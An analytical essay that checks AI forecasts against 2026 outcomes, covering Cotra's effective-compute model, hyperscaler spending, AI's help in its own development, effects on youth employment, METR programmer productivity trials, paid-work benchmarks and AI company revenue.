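The critics were therefore right that scaling up pretraining would not be enough, but mostly wrong about how large a change it would take to get this far. It is still unclear whether the remaining gaps, such as learning on the job, require a bigger change. Success with reasoning is weak evidence on this question, because developers could check answers in mathematics but had no comparable way to evaluate a year of office work.

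### Cotra's forecast of inputs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast the inputs to AI separately from the date of human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares its forecasts of those inputs with what happened.

Cotra began with GPT-3, which took about 10^23 calculations to train. She then used several comparisons with biology to guess how many a human-level system might need. One used the computing done by a human brain, and the largest used all the computing done by animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 calculations. After weighting these guesses, she estimated how quickly the industry would scale up from GPT-3 to the amount needed.

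She measured the industry's progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses twice as many chips and its researchers halve the computing needed for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model, and in 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. The forecast figure in the table's first row follows from the other two rows.

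| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | about 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for companies training each model for longer. Their big mistake was assuming that methods would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year compounds to about 600-fold, while growth of 10.7 times a year compounds to about 140,000-fold.

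Cotra said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a simple score than on something as broad as human-level AI. Later research suggested the reverse, that methods improve slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the best savings, and much faster on hard ones.

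Other estimates agree with the higher figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, from Epoch AI, Amodei and a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Amodei's was a guess, but the other two were based on data.

The forecasters' figures implied that better methods would account for about a fifth of the growth in effective compute, counted in multiples, but they accounted for nearly half. Progress depended on new ideas much more than this leading scaling-based forecast had assumed, as the critics would expect. But the ideas also came much faster than forecast, which counts against the critics' view. Most of them improved the design and training of existing models rather than replacing those models in the way LeCun has in mind.

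When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. The date reached about 2030 only when Crox also changed the estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. Crox chose 2.5% and admitted that such figures are hard to ground in data. The growth rates therefore explain only part of the change, though Astral Codex Ten credits them with all of it. Astral Codex Ten is also impressed that correcting one or two numbers brings the forecast so close to what people now expect, but today's forecasters look at the same growth rates, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. No one has tested Cotra's estimate of how much computing human-level AI needs, which is the part Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, distrusted most. If effective compute passes that amount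 and human-level AI still hasn't arrived, the critics will have strong evidence that the problem was harder than the model assumed.

Yudkowsky had also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, none has appeared, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was a kink in an otherwise predictable trend. A critic could fairly reply that almost any new idea can be counted as an efficiency gain when progress is measured in effective compute, so smooth growth in that measure doesn't prove that no important idea was needed.

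### What the companies spend

Most of the money goes into data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the largest cloud companies, and its 2026 figure is partly an estimate.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
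| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

Other counts differ because companies define capital spending differently. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts new leases and puts the 2025 total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle near $500 billion. It finds that spending has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 at that rate. In October, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the likely total for five technology giants at up to $828 billion.

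The increase in spending has been large but fairly predictable over short periods. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the result was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Over the whole year, the companies have exceeded their own plans. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $640 billion, and by October they planned to spend $720 to 740 billion, according to calculations in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's plan would have been $5 billion higher if its suppliers had delivered on time.

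The spending totals, which have risen fivefold since 2023, combine the cost of developing AI with the cost of running it for customers and of ordinary cloud computing, so the rise doesn't prove that progress became more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers' own work. Two of its analysts found that the supply of AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Much of the extra spending therefore reflects demand for the models, which is hardly a sign that the technology has disappointed.

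Spending by a single developer is more relevant, though it has the same problem. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion, about 23 times as much, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic serves far more customers now, so the cost of developing its models has probably grown less than that, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

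This pace can't last indefinitely. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and in June it found that five large companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses brought in. 80,000 Hours expects limits on resources to constrain growth between about 2028 and 2032. By then, at current growth rates, AI would be using a huge share of the world's chips and much of its electricity and technical staff, and a single model might cost $1 trillion to train. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, progress would probably slow, and forecasts that assume continued growth would be too early even if researchers met no new obstacle.

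### Whether AI makes its own development easier

AI could reduce the human effort that further progress requires, but the evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon's documentation also lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

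A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that handing work to AI is speeding up the company's development, but stresses that no system can yet design its own successor unaided. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

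Google's October report is the more credible of its two accounts. It gave specific figures that made the company's AI look less transformative, even though companies have commercial reasons to say that their AI is improving itself. But Kavukcuoglu may also be right if much of AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, as the AI Futures Project now assumes. Each step would then take more total work than the last, and progress would have become harder in that sense. The October report isn't enough to establish this, because nobody knows how fast Google would have progressed without AI's help.

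## Jobs, productivity and revenue

By mid-2026 AI had not put most lawyers, doctors and programmers out of work, so the boldest predictions of early 2023 were wrong. Young people were finding it harder to get jobs that AI can partly do, though economists disagree about how much AI is to blame. Experienced programmers gained less from AI tools in early 2025 than experts had predicted. By the end of that year, AI companies' revenue was almost twice what a group of enthusiasts had forecast. All these results depend on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

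### The predictions of early 2023

Chollet recalled people predicting mass unemployment, perhaps within a year, but named none of them. The best-known written estimates from the time were more careful. In March 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They expected AI to take over part of most people's work but to replace relatively few workers outright. In the same month Eloundou and colleagues estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, but they declined to predict when.

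A prediction by Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, was closer to the mood Chollet described. Mostaque said in mid-2023 that there would be no programmers in five years, that is, by mid-2028.

The one-year version has clearly failed. Chollet pointed out that American employment had risen, but this is weak evidence, because employment can grow for other reasons while AI replaces some workers. A better test is to compare jobs that AI can help with to jobs that it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did this with American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning roughly how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.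 The sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, so it overstates growth, but mass replacement of office workers would still have been obvious.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The same records show a worse result for people aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier, meaning that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of exposed jobs disappeared.

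Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 is a recent hire, so any hiring slowdown would affect this group first. That helps explain why older workers show no comparable gap, but not why jobs exposed to AI did worse than others.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) gives reasons for and against blaming AI for the gap. The gap remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. However, the gap shrinks when education is taken into account, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. The paper calls its findings descriptive and does not claim to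 have measured AI's effect.

Economists in other countries have looked for the same pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied French hiring in *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* describes a Swedish study of the country's entire workforce. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in Canada. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), looked at employment as a whole.

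| Country | Young workers in exposed jobs | Wider picture |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to June 2026 | Employment 19% below where it would be had it kept pace | Employment grew even in the most exposed jobs |
| Sweden, to June 2025 | Employment down 6.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer | Fewer job advertisements, mainly because of a weak economy |
| France, since late 2022 | Permanent hiring down more than in less exposed jobs | Firms that use AI intensively have similar employment to others |
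| Canada | Youth hiring down, with little evidence that AI is to blame | Employment generally grew whatever the exposure, to December 2025 |

The American and Swedish figures differ partly because the studies used different methods. The Swedish economists compared workers at the same employer, which removes the effect of some firms having a bad year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment in earlier versions of their study and found gaps of 13% and then 16%. They now find that such estimates change more with the details of the calculation, so the smaller Swedish figure may be the safer guide to AI's possible effect.

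The French study measures hiring, which can fall without any loss of jobs. If ten people a year leave a firm of 100 and it replaces them all, it hires ten. If only eight leave, it hires eight, a fifth fewer, and still employs 100 people. Something like this seems to have happened in France, where people also left or lost permanent jobs less often. The fall in hiring still matters to people looking for work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts it at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

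In Canada, causes other than AI are easier to see. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the job market's weakness since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the office work that language models are good at. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, with little difference in how often workers lost or left those jobs. But it measured the change since 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

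AI has probably contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring, at least in the United States and Sweden, but nobody has shown how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. This fits what critics say about language models, which are strong on written knowledge and weak at improving on the job.

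### Call centres

Call centres should be among the easiest workplaces to automate, because the work consists of conversation and employers can measure almost everything about it. According to the forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and would cost pennies with AI. Start-ups have raised billions of dollars to replace these workers. The post says the start-ups had not succeeded because the technology wasn't good enough, and that some firms dismissed their call-centre staff and soon hired them back.

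Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call-centre employment was still growing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to the magazine that AI may help foreign workers by making language less of a barrier. A company can then move a job abroad instead of automating it.

Slow adoption alone doesn't easily explain why so many of these jobs have survived, because these employers had a strong reason to automate and many tried.

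### How much AI speeds up programmers

Employment figures are a poor measure of how much AI helps people who keep their jobs. METR tested this directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers from major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do, most of them taking an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it.

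In METR's experiment, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists whom METR had asked to predict the result expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers expected 38%. The result favours the critics, and it is one of the few cases in which a controlled experiment has contradicted experts' written forecasts of AI's practical usefulness.

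METR's (2025) trial covered only sixteen developers, who knew their projects extremely well and used AI tools from early 2025. METR considered the finding that people are bad at estimating speedup from AI much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR 2026). AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

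If programmers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most, METR's study can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and the other seven to nine and a half. Her work then takes 69.5 hours instead of 100, so AI makes her 1.44 times as fast. If she leaves those three tasks out of the study, METR would measure 66.5 hours instead of 70, which makes her appear 1.05 times as fast. A 2026 reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, adjusts for the missing tasks and programmers using values chosen to favour AI. This raises the estimate of the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%.

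People's own estimates are much higher.

| Period | Who | Measured speed | Speed they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | 0.84× | 1.25× |
| Late 2025 | 10 of the same programmers | 1.2× | – |
| Late 2025 | 47 new programmers | 1.04× | – |
| Early 2026 | 349 technical workers | – | 3× |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's staff | – | about 4× |

METR (2026) surveyed the 349 workers about the value of their work as well as their speed. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would have taken her two days, but that she would not have bothered to build without AI. The typical respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff count the time their present tasks would have taken without AI, including many tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR's own employees, who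 know how badly people misjudged the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

No trial has tested the models of late 2026, so the real speed-up could be well above 1.2. The growth in people's estimates is more informative than their level. Anthropic's staff raised their estimate of their own speed-up from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Exaggeration alone would explain that rise only if they had begun to exaggerate much more.

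### Tests of paid work

OpenAI designed GDPval to measure directly how well AI does paid work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best system matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. By mid-2026 the top score was about 83%, the figure used in the scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions.

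The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including architectural plans, animations and video games. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

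GDPval provides clear instructions and the necessary files, and most of its tasks call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Many of the freelance projects take longer and require several kinds of software, and one broken file can make a whole project worthless to the client. A model can therefore write an excellent report and still fail most freelance projects. However, the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to late 2026 because it predates both GPT-6 Astra and the large gains in long tasks and computer use that preceded that model.

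### Revenue and public concern

The benchmark forecasts in AI Digest's survey were about right, but its revenue forecast was too low. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (what companies would earn in a year at their current rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI puts it at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling Epoch's figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Measured from $6.4 billion, their forecast amounted to 1.3 doublings, while actual revenue went through 2.2, or 1.7 times the forecast pace. The forecasters expected AI to progress quickly, but they badly underestimated how much customers would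 pay for it.

By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year for several years, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Revenue was behind the projection Aschenbrenner made in 2024, so not every forecast had been too low.

Revenue is stronger evidence that AI is useful than a benchmark score is, because customers can stop paying for something that doesn't help them. But some of the money comes from people trying AI out, and companies can increase revenue by selling at a loss. The total was also still small compared with what people earn for the same kinds of work. Americans receive well over $10 trillion a year in wages, and $30.4 billion from customers worldwide equalled less than a third of 1% of that.

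The same forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4%, which gives a pace ratio of between 0.11 and 0.15. A few forecasters predicted more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. The question is a crude measure of concern, since someone can worry a lot about AI and still name inflation. Even so, the forecasters erred in the direction critics would expect, by overestimating how much AI would change ordinary life.

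Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports his view, except on revenue.

### Slow adoption or weak AI

Critics infer from the modest effect on jobs that AI is much less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. The usual reply is that adoption takes time. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century often replaced the steam engine with a single motor that drove the same shafts and belts. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Computers were also common in offices for years before economists could detect their effect in the productivity figures.

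French companies seem to be at a similar stage. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that about two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of those had seen productivity gains so far. The firms expected larger gains, and moderately fewer jobs, over the next three years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this reply into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. AI can speed up the first, but the others depend on how fast people and institutions change, and safety rules slow them further where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the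 internet. They expect people to spend more time directing and checking AI as it takes over tasks.

On this view, even very capable AI would change the economy slowly, so slow change is not evidence that AI has disappointed. The theory fits the French survey well, and it also fits Goldman Sachs's expectation that AI would change most jobs rather than eliminate them.

Patel gave a strong reply in a December 2025 essay. He argued that companies have to reorganise to use a tool, but a system that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into the existing organisation, as a new employee does. It would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all the company's messages and documents within minutes, and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Firms hire people constantly, despite the cost and the risk of choosing badly. Patel concluded that people were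 blaming slow adoption when the real problem was that AI systems lacked necessary abilities. If the systems had those abilities, he argued, AI companies would be earning a large share of the trillions paid to office workers.

His argument is convincing about full replacements. Having to settle who is responsible for mistakes and what the system may access would hardly hold back every employer for years, least of all call centres. The payroll data are therefore good evidence that no AI available before mid-2026 could simply take over an ordinary remote job. There may be early signs of change in France, where Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs to how easily people can do those jobs from home. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work did not account for the American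 gap.

The argument is much weaker as evidence of how far away human-level AI is. If a system can do 90% of a job but can't be trusted with the rest, the employer still needs a person and has to reorganise the work to benefit from the system. Such a system would spread as slowly as any other tool. An improvement that covered the last 10% might look small on a benchmark, but it would let the system replace the worker. Employment figures would change little until then, so they can't distinguish AI that is nearly good enough from AI that is decades away.

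AI companies are the best place to tell whether AI's use is limited by slow adoption or by missing abilities, because their staff know the tools well and have strong reasons to use them. At Google, people were still involved in most code changes in October 2026, and slow adoption does not explain this well.
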